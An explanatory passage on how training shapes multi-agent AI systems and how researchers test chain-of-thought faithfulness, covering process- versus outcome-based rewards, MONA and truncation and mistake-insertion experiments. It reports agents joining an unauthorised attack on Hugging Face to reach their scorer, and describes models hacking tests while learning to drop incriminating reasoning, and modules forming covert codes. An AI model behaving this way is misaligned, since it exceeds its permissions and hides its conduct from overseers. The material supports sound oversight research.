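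Wentworth accepted that consequence. He argued that large programs written by people are hard to interpret too, and that many ordinary bugs arise because a variable no longer holds what its name suggests. For example, one part of a program might count "days late" in working days while another treats the number as calendar days. He agreed that the problem is much worse when training or some other automatic process builds the system. A commenter took this as an admission that neural networks are harder to interpret. Wentworth answered that neural networks have to be compared with systems that can solve the same problems, and that people can't write such systems by hand.

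The objection shows that labels make a difference. Someone who can trace a decision can find the branch that led to a refusal and correct it, which is much harder in a neural network. But the reply about new situations still stands, because tracing one decision explains only that decision. Similarly, a complete transcript of a large system may explain a particular result step by step without enabling the reader to predict what the system will do in a new situation.

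### Training models to find the big picture

Kaplan's answer was to train more models to extract the overall picture from the text. This is appealing because a model can process millions of words and compare messages that no person would see side by side. Given transcripts of several runs, it could detect that the flat chooser's recommendation changed with the order of comparison.

But the model's report can fail in the same ways as any other text about a system. A model that reduces 70,000 messages to ten has far more room to select one-sidedly than one that picks three findings out of 20. If people reward it for reports they find convincing, it may learn to write convincing reports even when they are inaccurate, just as an AI guarding the diamond may learn to describe what the camera shows instead of whether the diamond is still there.

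*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is the only attempt on the public record to read text on this scale. It concerns about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The agents' reasoning explained much of what they wanted. Of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, 97 apparently hoped to learn about, or gain access to, the program that scored their test, though METR did not have time to check that count in detail. But agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and it was unclear from their text why they were so willing to work for the group. One researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate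 whether that was the reason.

METR's investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, so the investigation was also a rough trial of Kaplan's answer. The work would have been impossible in the time available without these readers. But one overlooked a large amount of data, another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and the readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The readers also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR could check only part of it.

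This is evidence against relying on a general-purpose model with good instructions. Kaplan proposed models trained for the job, which might do better. To test this, developers could build many small systems, half of them with a known large-scale property, such as prices that spiral upwards or choices that depend on order. The reading model would receive only the text from each system and predict whether the property was present. Developers would count false alarms as well as successes, because a model could detect every spiral by predicting one every time.

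Developers could also train the reading model on questions that later events will answer. The model might have to predict whether a price will pass £100 within ten rounds, and the developers would then run the system to check. It would earn its reward for being right, regardless of how convincing its report was. This method doesn't cover every question people care about. For example, no single event will reveal whether a group of agents has an aim, though a model that understood the aim should make better predictions in many situations.

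### Two checks on the whole

People can test an explanation, whether it came from a person or a model, by checking whether it helps them predict what the system will do. One group reads transcripts from some runs, then writes down what it expects the system to do on new inputs before anyone runs it. A second group does the same after seeing only the inputs and results from the earlier runs, without the text between them. If both groups predict equally well, the text has added nothing to the first group's understanding of the system.

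The new inputs should be ones on which rival explanations disagree. Suppose one reader believes that the two bookshop pricing agents drive prices up whenever they compete, and another has worked out that each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25. Both would predict a rise from a different starting price. But if the second shop adds 1% instead of 25%, the first reader will still expect a rise, while the second will predict that a £20 book costs £19.96 after 20 rounds.

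If a system usually gives the correct answer, readers can also predict its output well by ignoring the transcript and solving the problem themselves. It helps to count the cases where the system was wrong separately, because predicting those outputs well should require understanding the system, not just the task.

Small trials can mislead too. If readers with the text predict 45 of 50 results and readers without it predict 40 of 50, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With 200 predictions in each group and the same percentages, chance would produce such a gap about one time in 200.

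A more demanding check is to turn the reader's explanation into an explicit procedure and see whether it performs as well as the system. Christiano gave the underlying reason in his reply to Kaplan, which is that people who understood why a process led to good results could have built it themselves. One person writes down the rules, and someone else, or a simple program, applies them to new inputs without access to the system. If 95% of the loans the system approves are repaid, but only 80% are repaid when the written rules are used to approve the same number of people, the explanation is missing something that matters.

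Rules do not fully explain a result if whoever applies them supplies the missing skill. An instruction such as "approve the applicant if the business plan is sound" could work very well when applied by an experienced banker or a capable language model, but it leaves out how to judge whether a plan is sound, which is most of what needs explaining. Rules that a short program can carry out avoid this problem, but they exclude explanations that depend on ordinary human judgement.

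A procedure can perform as well as the system and still work differently. Suppose both answer yes-or-no questions and are right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same answer only 68% of the time, since both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. A comparison should therefore include how often they agree, especially on questions the system gets wrong.

Many capable systems will fail this check even when their text gives true reasons for a particular answer. A doctor may recognise a disease from long experience but be unable to write rules that would let a beginner do so, and Barnes and Christiano expected models that learn patterns from data to have the same limitation. Much of what makes such a system good at its task was learnt during training and does not appear in the text, so a reader has to look at what the system learnt for the rest of the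 explanation.

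## Find out what training rewarded: emergent and directly optimised behaviour

Two systems can produce the same transcript after very different training. Paul Christiano's reply to Kaplan was about this difference in training, which transcripts don't show. He thought developers had a real choice between two ways to build a network whose parts communicate in natural language.

In process-based training, a judge who has not seen the final result scores each step, and the step is rewarded for being good in itself. Developers hope that a good process will lead to a good outcome. Outcome-based training instead rewards any step if the final result is good, whether or not a judge would have approved of the step. Christiano considered process-based training safe and outcome-based training dangerous by default.

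### Bad behaviour that training produced

Kaplan worried about bad behaviour that is emergent even though every step is interpretable. Christiano replied that after outcome-based training, it would not be fair to call the behaviour "emergent" or the steps "interpretable".

Behaviour is emergent when it arises from how a system's parts combine and training did not teach it to any part. The runaway price of the book is emergent because the two pricing agents follow fixed rules, and neither rule aims at a high price. Behaviour is directly optimised when training selected it because it raised the reward. If a system misbehaves because misbehaviour earned reward, gradient descent produced the misbehaviour in the same way it produced the system's skill.

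Christiano also denied that the steps would be interpretable in the sense that matters. A reader might understand each step without knowing why the whole process works, and anyone who did know could have trained the parts on that process instead. Being able to fit the information into English offers little reassurance if the words don't work the way the reader expects.

This argument is slightly incomplete, because people sometimes learn why something works after finding it by trial and error. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained its effect in 1971. Researchers could likewise study an outcome-trained system, discover why it succeeds and write the method down. But that understanding would come from the extra study, not from the readable text, and Christiano's description applies until someone has a written method that performs as well as the system.

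He conceded that process-based training would probably limit capability about as much as debate and similar methods do, since judges can't reward a step whose value they can't recognise, and gradient descent may find things that people never would. He still thought it might be good enough if things went well or people were willing to show a lot of restraint.

Process-based training can still produce some emergent bad behaviour, as in the tree of cautious people who together oppose nearly every project. It also leaves some problems of inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained model pursues what its training rewarded or something else that happened to earn the same reward. A summary module that learnt to be accurate and one that learnt to produce whatever its judges approved would behave alike as long as the judges noticed every error.

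### What the reward formula leaves out

Outcome-based training can change how a system uses words without anyone intending it, and the mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how. Let X be the input, T the text that a model writes, and R the reward for the final result. The model writes T with probability p(T | X), which depends on its weights. A standard method, the policy gradient, changes the weights in this direction:

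∇E[R] = E[R × ∇ log p(T | X)]

E is the average over many attempts, and ∇ is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the change in a quantity when that weight rises slightly. The left side is therefore the direction that raises the average reward fastest. On the right, ∇ log p(T | X) is the direction that makes the text T more probable, and R determines how far to move. Text that preceded a high reward becomes more probable, and text that preceded a negative reward becomes less probable.

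The formula follows from the definition of an average. The average reward is the sum of p(T | X) × R over all possible texts T. The slope of p is p times the slope of log p, so the slope of the sum is the average of R × ∇ log p(T | X).

This calculation uses the probability of the text T and the reward that followed it, but not the meaning of T. Replacing every word in the vocabulary with an arbitrary symbol would not change the weight updates.

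Meaning still influences training, even though it isn't part of the reward formula. A language model starts with ordinary usage because it first learnt to predict human text. If a later part of the system reads the text in its ordinary sense, false statements will often lead to bad results and low rewards. Training may therefore preserve ordinary meaning for a long time, but only until another use of the words gets a higher reward. Language drift, the movement of a system's language away from ordinary usage, can then begin.

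The late-delivery complaints show how this might happen. The choice between "arrived late" and "was delayed" brought refunds to 90% of old customers but only 10% of new ones. Suppose the shop had trained the summary module and the refund module to maximise retained revenue, meaning later sales minus refunds. A refund costs £20. Old customers spend another £40 if they receive one and leave if they don't. New customers never return either way. A refund then raises retained revenue by £20 for an old customer and lowers it by £20 for a new one.

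Before training, the two phrases are nearly interchangeable, but chance leaves small differences. Say the summary module writes "arrived late" for 52% of old customers and 48% of new ones. The refund module pays 52% of the time after "arrived late" and 48% of the time after "was delayed". With equal numbers of old and new customers, the average reward per complaint in pounds is:

10 × (a − b) × (c − d)

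Here a and b are the shares of old and new customers whose summary is "arrived late", and c and d are the chances of a refund after "arrived late" and "was delayed". The product of the two brackets is the gap between the groups' refund rates. At the start the reward is 10 × 0.04 × 0.04, which is less than 2p.

The two differences reinforce each other. Because "arrived late" leads to slightly more refunds, the reward rises if the summary module uses that phrase more for old customers and less for new ones. The more it does so, the more the reward rises when the refund module treats the phrases differently. Once the refund rates reach 90% and 10%, the system earns £8 per complaint. If chance had linked "was delayed" to old customers and to refunds, that phrase would have become the signal instead.

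Each module becomes slightly more likely to repeat whatever it did before a higher reward, and neither needs any idea of loyalty or concealment for this to happen. The private code is still directly optimised. An auditor who mistook it for an accident might reset the summary module and consider the problem solved, but the next round of training would reward a new code for the same reason.

### Diagnosing a particular case

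An evaluator should start with the training records to find out what determined the reward and whether the person or program that gave it had seen the final result. A reward based on sales figures, test results or users' ratings of the final answer depends on the outcome.

Developers can also select for outcomes without reinforcement learning. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) counts automated search for better network designs as outcome supervision, alongside gradient descent and the policy gradient. By the same reasoning, a team that trains 20 versions of a system on good steps and keeps the one with the best sales has selected for sales.

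The amount of selection matters, though. Choosing among 20 versions provides at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about outcomes. That is enough to pick out a version that happens to treat old customers better, but hardly enough to build an elaborate code from scratch. A million scored attempts can provide far more information.

Records may be missing or ambiguous, so it helps to test the system as well. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so an evaluator can give each copy the same 100 complaints, keeping the number of modules fixed, and measure the gap in refund rates. If the gap grows from 4 to 80 percentage points as the reward rises, that suggests training produced it.

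To look for emergence, the evaluator instead adds more parts without changing how each part behaves. In the tree of cautious people, false alarms increased with each added level, although nobody learnt anything.

Neither comparison is conclusive. Process-based training also changes the parts, and changed parts may combine in new ways, so emergent behaviour can grow during training. Adding parts can also strengthen a behaviour that each part learnt because it was rewarded. A more convincing test is to change the reward and train again from the same starting point. If new customers are now the valuable ones and the refund gap reverses, the reward caused the gap. The evaluator should repeat the training several times, because the phrase that becomes the signal can vary by chance. This would be expensive for a large model, and a cheaper trial on a small one might miss strategies that only the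 large model can learn.

| Test | Result if training selected the behaviour | Result if the behaviour is emergent |
|---|---|---|
| Compare copies saved during training, with the number of parts fixed | It grows as the reward rises | It has no steady relation to the reward |
| Add parts without further training | It need not grow | It often appears or grows |
| Reverse what the reward favours and train again | It reverses or disappears | It usually remains |

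An emergent behaviour can also become directly optimised. If the bookshops' owners began to train their pricing agents on profit, and the first few price rises happened to increase profit, training would reinforce the rises. The rises would then be directly optimised, even though they began as an accidental result of two rules.

An evaluator who can't retrain the system can at least work out which text would earn the most reward. The Alignment Research Center took a similar approach when judging its contest, warning entrants to expect counterexamples in which a model chooses whatever output scores best on the training measure. Entrants had to explain why a model would not learn to do that, or why their method would work even if it did.

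In the complaints system, the modules can earn the highest possible reward, £10 per complaint, only if the summaries perfectly separate old customers from new ones. The evaluator therefore knows to look for a code that does this, though a real system may not have learnt one.

### The case for rewarding steps

*Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* traces the idea of process supervision mainly to Christiano, by way of Holden Karnofsky, who cited Ought. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* defines process-based systems as ones that divide a task in a way people can understand and whose reasoning steps are supervised directly. Outcome-based systems rely on end-to-end optimisation, which adjusts all the parts together according to the final result.

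People often trust a result because of how someone arrived at it. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. People can also judge a literature review by its steps. To find out whether to take iron supplements, a person can search for trials, discard those with unsuitable participants or a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. Each step can be done well or badly regardless of whether the supplements later help.

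Ought gave two main reasons to train AI this way. First, outcomes are often unavailable. Nobody can wait 30 years to find out whether a policy forecast deserved its reward, but a judge can assess its reasoning today. Second, a system can game a measure of outcomes. If it is easier to make outcomes look good than to make them good, a sufficiently capable system trained to get high scores will eventually just make them look good.

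Ought also used MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, to show why sensible-looking parts may mislead. MuZero consists of three networks. One turns an observation into an internal state, one predicts how an action will change that state, and one predicts the value of the state and the best next action. Training adjusted all three together to produce rewarding moves and to be consistent with each other, so the internal states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the second network looks like a model of the game. Outcome-based training can also lead modules that exchange English sentences to use them in ways a person would not recognise, although the sentences will still look familiar.

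Many systems fall in between. A question-answering system might have one model that writes search queries, another that extracts passages and a third that summarises them. Developers could train each model on human examples of its job. Or they could train most of the system this way but reward the query writer whenever users like the final answer, which would make the queries less trustworthy than the system's other outputs. Ought describes WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web, as trained in this second way.

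Developers have a strong incentive to move towards outcome-based systems. Ought admitted that training a whole system on any single measure can almost always improve that measure, but that the system's parts soon lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained end to end replaced more structured systems and performed much better. Ought imagined that an advanced process-based system might protect itself by rejecting any change that would blur the roles of its parts, but conceded that this would work only in fairly narrow conditions.

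Ought also pointed out that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training sets each layer's weights to whatever makes the whole network work well. "Process-based" therefore describes the connections between modules. Inside a module that writes summaries, training still selects whatever computation produces summaries the judge likes.

### Results from mathematics

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They measured final-answer error, which is how often the answer is wrong, and trace error, which is how often the reasoning contains a mistake.

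A model can write incorrect steps and still give the correct answer. For example, it might have to find the total cost of three pens at £2 each and four pencils at £1.50 each. If it writes "3 × 2 = 5, 4 × 1.50 = 7, and 5 + 7 = 12", both multiplications are wrong but the answer of £12 is right. Training that rewards correct final answers would make this text more probable.

Uesato and colleagues found that outcome-based training reduced wrong answers efficiently, because it needed less human labelling. Process-based feedback, or something that approximates it, helped to achieve a low trace error as well. They recommended outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based feedback in most other cases, such as teaching, where the steps themselves matter.

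OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* later reported a result more favourable to process-based training. It compared reward models, which learn to score other models' attempts, and found that one trained with feedback on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained with feedback on final results. OpenAI hoped that process supervision might prove both safer and more effective, but said it was unknown how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

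That is a serious limitation, because mathematics is unusually well suited to process-based training. A judge can check a step like 3 × 2 in a second and be certain, but has no comparable way to check whether a trial's participants were similar enough to the patient, or whether an agent was wise to ask a colleague for help.

Both results also concern whether the steps are true, not whether the model used them. If a judge rewards good steps and a program rewards right answers, a model can earn both rewards by writing a correct solution while working out the answer separately in its activations. This is less of a worry at a natural-language bottleneck.

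### The judge can be wrong too

Process-based training optimises something too, namely what looks good to the judge. The judge's score replaces R in the policy gradient, and the rest of the formula stays the same. A model may learn to write whatever the judge approves of, including errors the judge doesn't notice.

But the judge reads the text, so its meaning can now affect the score, as far as the judge understands and checks it. A judge who compares each summary with its complaint would give "arrived late" and "was delayed" the same score. When every text earns the same score, the changes to the weights cancel out on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and equal scores don't favour one text over another. The reward then no longer encourages a code, but it doesn't remove an existing one either. If the summary module began by writing "arrived late" for 52% of old customers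 and 48% of new ones, that difference could remain.

*MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, turns this into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. Under MONA it earns only the sum of two parts:

reward for a step = rᴵ + rᴬ

The first part, rᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. The system can still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can predict that they will probably help. An opaque strategy earns no extra approval and probably has drawbacks, so Farquhar and colleagues argue that training gives the system no incentive to learn one.

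In the complaints system, training would reward the summary module only for the judge's approval, but could still reward the refund module for retained revenue. The refund module would learn to exploit the small accidental difference between the phrases by paying only after "arrived late". Old customers would get refunds 52% of the time and new ones 48%. The shop should still fix this slight bias, but the gap would be 4 points instead of 80, because training wouldn't reward the summary module for widening it.

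The average reward would also fall from £8 to 40p. Here the shop would lose only money it made by treating customers unfairly. In other tasks, some of the lost reward would come from good strategies that the overseer failed to appreciate, which is the limit on capability Christiano expected.

MONA replaces schemes for gaming the reward over several steps with ones that fit into a single step, which Farquhar and colleagues consider easier to address. For example, a judge might prefer "The parcel arrived nine days late" to "The customer says that the parcel arrived nine days late" because it sounds more definite. The summary module would then learn to state customers' claims as facts. Someone could discover this by checking one summary against one delivery record, whereas with the two-module code, each summary would pass that check.

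How much easier this is depends on how much a single step contains. Kaplan thought the power of the subsystems was a crucial question. Christiano thought it mattered much less with process-based training, since each subsystem would be doing something that people understand. Christiano's answer seems right for a module that writes one-line summaries. But a module that writes a 10,000-line program in one step could fit a long and harmful plan into it, and a judge who approved the program after reading its description would not really understand what the module was doing.

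Sales outcomes can also influence training through the judges. If the shop replaces judges whose approved summaries led to lost sales, the remaining judges will tend to prefer summaries that bring in revenue, perhaps without knowing why. The same happens if a judge sees last month's sales before scoring this month's summaries. An evaluator should therefore ask how a company chooses and corrects its judges, as well as what they see.

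### Reasoning that the grader never reads

Developers who want an honest chain of thought may leave it out of the grading. A grader that penalised suspicious reasoning could teach a model to hide its reasoning rather than change its behaviour. If the grader is given only the output, it can't reward reasoning for looking innocent.

But the reward still affects the reasoning. With Y for the output and T for the chain of thought, the policy gradient has two terms:

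E[R × ∇ log p(T | X)] + E[R × ∇ log p(Y | X, T)]

The first term changes how the model reasons, and the second changes how it writes its output. The reasoning changes even when the reward R depends only on the output Y, because training also assigns credit for the output to the reasoning that came before it.

A hypothetical coding model always cheats by writing programs that recognise the test cases instead of solving the problem. Half the time its reasoning spells out this plan, and half the time it contains only "Make the tests pass". The grader rejects 60% of the programs that follow an explicit plan, because the cheating tends to be cruder, but only 20% of those that follow the vague sentence. The vague reasoning succeeds twice as often, so training makes it more common. Eventually the explicit plans will almost disappear, even though the model still cheats every time and the grader never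 reads its reasoning.

This depends on candid reasoning leading to lower rewards. If both kinds of reasoning led to equally successful programs, the first term would favour neither. And if the grader caught all cheating, the model would have to solve the problems to get any reward, so the open statements might disappear because the cheating had stopped. Someone who noticed only that the suspicious sentences were becoming rarer could not tell whether the model had stopped cheating or was still cheating without saying so.

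A model that learns to keep incriminating remarks out of its answers may also start to keep them out of its reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders are not given the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, which rules out a direct reward for innocent-looking reasoning but leaves both of these indirect effects possible. The formula doesn't show how large the effects are in a particular model. To measure them, developers could plant a known form of cheating, train on outputs alone, and track separately how often the model cheats and how often it mentions the cheating in its reasoning.

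### Adding outcomes to a process, or controls to an outcome

Christiano regarded process-based and outcome-based training as ends of a spectrum. He preferred to start with process-based training and carefully add things that people don't understand. He was uneasy about starting with outcome-based training and adding controls, such as paraphrasing, narrower bottlenecks or smaller parts, until the system seemed safe.

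Training continues to reward any behaviour that controls fail to block. Suppose the shop puts a paraphraser between its two modules. Nine times out of ten it picks one of the two phrases at random, and otherwise it leaves the summary unchanged. This cuts the maximum reward for using the code from £10 per complaint to £1. Because the reward is still positive, the modules may learn the code anyway, only more slowly. The summary module could also switch to a code based on which facts it includes, which no paraphraser would remove.

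Developers also commonly penalise a model for moving away from its original probabilities, partly to keep its language normal. In the complaints system, a shift from writing "arrived late" half the time to 90% of the time is only about 0.53 bits by the usual measure. At a penalty of £1 per bit, the summary module would lose 53p per complaint and the system would still gain £8. A much heavier penalty would weaken the code but also hold back useful learning. Both phrases are normal English, so the penalty would depend little on whether the module used them honestly.

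Starting from the process-based end, the shop might write a fixed rule that refunds any parcel more than a certain number of days late, and use the sales figures only to set that number. Christiano similarly suggested optimising a small number of features within a space that people understand reasonably well. The number might be too high to be fair, but it would be the same for everyone, so it could not become a code for old customers. If the shop considered only whole numbers from 1 to 30, someone could work out the refunds for every setting in an afternoon.

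## Test whether the result depends on the text

Knowing what training rewarded helps an evaluator guess how a system might misuse its words, but the evaluator has to intervene on the text to find out whether a result depends on it. The test that takes the least compute is to cut the text short and ask for the answer, which needs one brief run of the model. The one that takes the most is to have the model replace a single sentence a hundred times and continue each version to the end. These tests address only whether the system used the text, not whether it used the text for its meaning.

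### The original tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed the tests on which most later work builds. Their main model was a chat assistant with 175 billion weights. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections and wrote 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains were short, with an average of four sentences. Lanham and colleagues changed them in four ways:

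- They cut the chain after each sentence, and also before the first, and asked for an answer at once.
- They had another model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake. The assistant continued from there and then answered.
- They replaced the chain with rows of dots of various lengths.
- They reworded the chain, to check whether the particular wording mattered.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The assistant calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%, which was one of the options. When a mistake changed 24% to 20%, the assistant got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the nearest option, although 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%. The mistake apparently changed the answer, but not to the option the altered calculation best supports.

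### Measuring the effect of cutting the text

Suppose a researcher cuts a model's chains of thought at several points and counts how often the model already gives the answer that it gave after the full text. It doesn't matter whether that answer is correct. The invented results are:

| Share of the text kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full text | 60% | 70% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

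The researcher plots these figures and joins them with straight lines. The area under each stretch is its width, 0.25, times its average height:

0.25 × (0.65 + 0.75 + 0.875 + 0.975) ≈ 0.81

The area above the curve is therefore about 0.19. It would be 0 if the model always gave its final answer before writing anything, and it grows as more answers change and as they change later in the text.

A low value shows that the model would usually have given the same answer without the text, not that the text is false. A model might compute 36 − 7 within its layers and then correctly write out the same calculation. It might also use the text to check its first answer, and might have changed that answer if the check had failed.

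The average can also combine two different groups of questions. In the example, the model gave its final answer to 60% of the questions before writing anything. If it kept to those answers at every cut, the other 40% account for the whole area above the curve, and the value for those questions alone is 0.47. In that case, it would be wrong to conclude that the text matters a little for every question.

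A high value also needs careful interpretation. A model may answer badly when interrupted because half an argument is unusual input. If its answers vary from run to run, some will differ even without the interruption.

Counting changed answers misses changes in confidence. *LIFT* (2025) instead measures how much the log-probability of the answer falls when a researcher removes a step and everything after it:

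log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, and r₁ to rₙ are the steps. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 after the full text and 0.3 when step i and every step after it are removed, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. The score measures the combined effect of removing all those steps, so it can't show that step i itself mattered.

### Large differences between tasks

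Lanham and colleagues found that dependence on the text varied enormously:

| Questions | Area above the curve, text cut short | Area above the curve, mistake inserted | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
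| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers in algebra, but fewer than 10% in the three science datasets. A model can also depend on a chain of thought that doesn't help it. The chain of thought often changed the answers to the logic questions but raised accuracy by only one point, and accuracy fell on HellaSwag.

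Inserted mistakes had a larger effect than cuts on every task. Part of that difference may be chance, because the model wrote a new continuation after each mistake, and a new continuation can reach a different answer even when the text before it is unchanged. A researcher can measure this by also having the model continue from the original sentence. If 20% of answers change after a mistake and 12% change without one, the mistake accounts for only eight percentage points.

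Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answer when they could write out their reasoning first. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On six tasks, it changed its answer more often than any other model in the series, including the smaller ones, which gained little from writing. On sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues suggested choosing a less capable model when a faithful explanation matters.

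These results are dated because the assistant was a 2023 model that wrote a few sentences when asked to. Later reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to write thousands of words before they answer.

### Cutting the text of reasoning models

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each reasoning model's text and added a sentence saying, in effect, that the model had enough information to answer. With three quarters of the text, accuracy hardly fell. With one quarter, nearly half of the originally correct answers were still correct. Some wrong answers also became right, which suggests that later reasoning had led the model to the wrong answer.

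*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that the last 15 to 30% of a chain has almost no influence on the answer. This is plausible because models often keep checking an answer they have already reached. The paper also found that a Gemma model was accurate on logic tasks even though its text seemed to interfere with answers it had already computed. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks the predicted answer as the text grows, which lets researchers measure how often the answer changes and how much the model writes after settling on one.

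How often a model changes its answer after writing a chain of thought depends heavily on its training. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers before and after the chain of thought, mostly on questions about common sense and analysis, where writing out the reasoning brings little benefit. Models that had learnt by imitating the text of a stronger reasoning model changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The models trained through reinforcement learning still corrected more mistakes than the chat models did.

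In the imitating models, confidence in the final answer often jumped at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole text was necessary. But the last step often states the answer, so the model may only have copied it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports this explanation, since models often copied a wrong value that researchers had put at the end of the text. Removing the end had less effect than changing it. Larger models depended less on the final part and more on earlier steps, so the older finding about model size may hold for only some parts of the text.

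Some reasoning models can also get around truncation by reasoning again in the answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* by comparing answers that the model may explain first with answers that it must give immediately. They found that models often added reasoning in the answer and often departed from the conclusion of their earlier text. A truncation test should therefore make the model answer immediately.

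### Mistakes that the model repairs

If inserting a mistake into the text doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake. The second explanation has become much more likely since 2023.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine reasoning models at five points in their own text. They inserted false steps, invented facts, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia, and sampled eight continuations each time. In most cases, the models nearly always reached the right answer in at least five of the eight. The strongest still succeeded more than 99% of the time after five wrong steps in a row.

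The text the researchers inserted clearly affected the reasoning that followed, but the answer stayed the same. When a passage about slavery interrupted a number puzzle, one model wrote that the passage was unrelated to the problem and returned to the puzzle. Such passages more than tripled the length of the remaining reasoning on average, although a few models account for much of that increase.

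The experiment used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so recovery was probably easier than usual. Recovery also depended more on the continuing model's ability than on which model wrote the text. The strongest of three models recovered in 97% of cases when it continued text from the weakest, while the weakest recovered in 67% when it continued text from the strongest.

A better test is to check how the model recovers from an error in the text. *RFEval* (2026) counts an open correction as faithful and a silent one as unfaithful. If a model reads that 36 − 7 is 19 and writes "that should be 29", a reader can see why its answer is 29. If it continues as though the text had said 29, the text no longer explains the answer.

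Xiong and colleagues went further and predicted how a model's conclusion should depend on its response to an inserted step. One such step restated the options of a multiple-choice question with the letters shifted, so that A became B and so on. The model's conclusion should shift too if it followed the new letters, and stay the same if it openly rejected the step. Other steps put an error into the option the model had chosen. On difficult science questions, six models behaved consistently in only 46 to 58% of cases.

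The form of the step also mattered. One model, QwQ-32B, responded consistently to shifted letters 40% of the time when the step looked like ordinary progress and 69% when it looked like a change of mind. Xiong and colleagues suspect that models sometimes overlook ordinary steps and continue their earlier reasoning. If so, a reader can't assume that every sentence in a chain has the same influence.

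### Filler of equal length

Writing might help a model even if the words don't matter, because each extra token gives it another position at which to compute. Lanham and colleagues tested this with their rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy. On some tasks accuracy fell slightly, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes the same null result for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but cautions that it may not hold for larger models.

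Meaningless text can improve a model's answers. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition problems that it had to answer immediately. The model solved 45% of them, and 51% when a meaningless sequence such as "1 2 3" came before the answer, a difference far too large to be chance. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop* found that filler also greatly helped the most capable models combine several remembered facts.

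An evaluator needs to measure accuracy with no text, with filler of equal length, and with the real text. Suppose the results are 45%, 51% and 90%. Extra positions can then account for about six points of the improvement, and the other 39 depend on something the filler did not provide. That may not be the meaning of the words, because researchers have also trained models to benefit from meaningless traces.

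Some researchers instead use filler to test whether the answer changes when the original text is removed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaces the whole chain with a single set of three dots, because earlier work found that repeated filler gave less reliable measurements. This removes the extra positions along with the words, so the evaluator can't tell which of the two the model needed.

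### Text from another question

A researcher can also swap in a complete chain of thought from a different question, as in the experiment with Poseidon and Vulcan. Suppose the model is asked the question about three boxes of eggs, but the text comes from a version with four boxes: "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 7 = 41." An answer of 41 shows the model depended on the text. An answer of 29 means it worked from the question, and any other number suggests the mismatch disrupted its calculation.

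A chain taken from another question is consistent with itself, unlike a chain with an inserted mistake. But it conflicts with the question the model was given, and the model may detect this. When von Recum and colleagues inserted the opening of an unrelated chain, one model followed it for a few steps and then returned to its original problem. The conflict is less obvious if the two questions differ in only one detail. The questions must also have different answers, or the researcher can't tell whether the model used the question or the chain.

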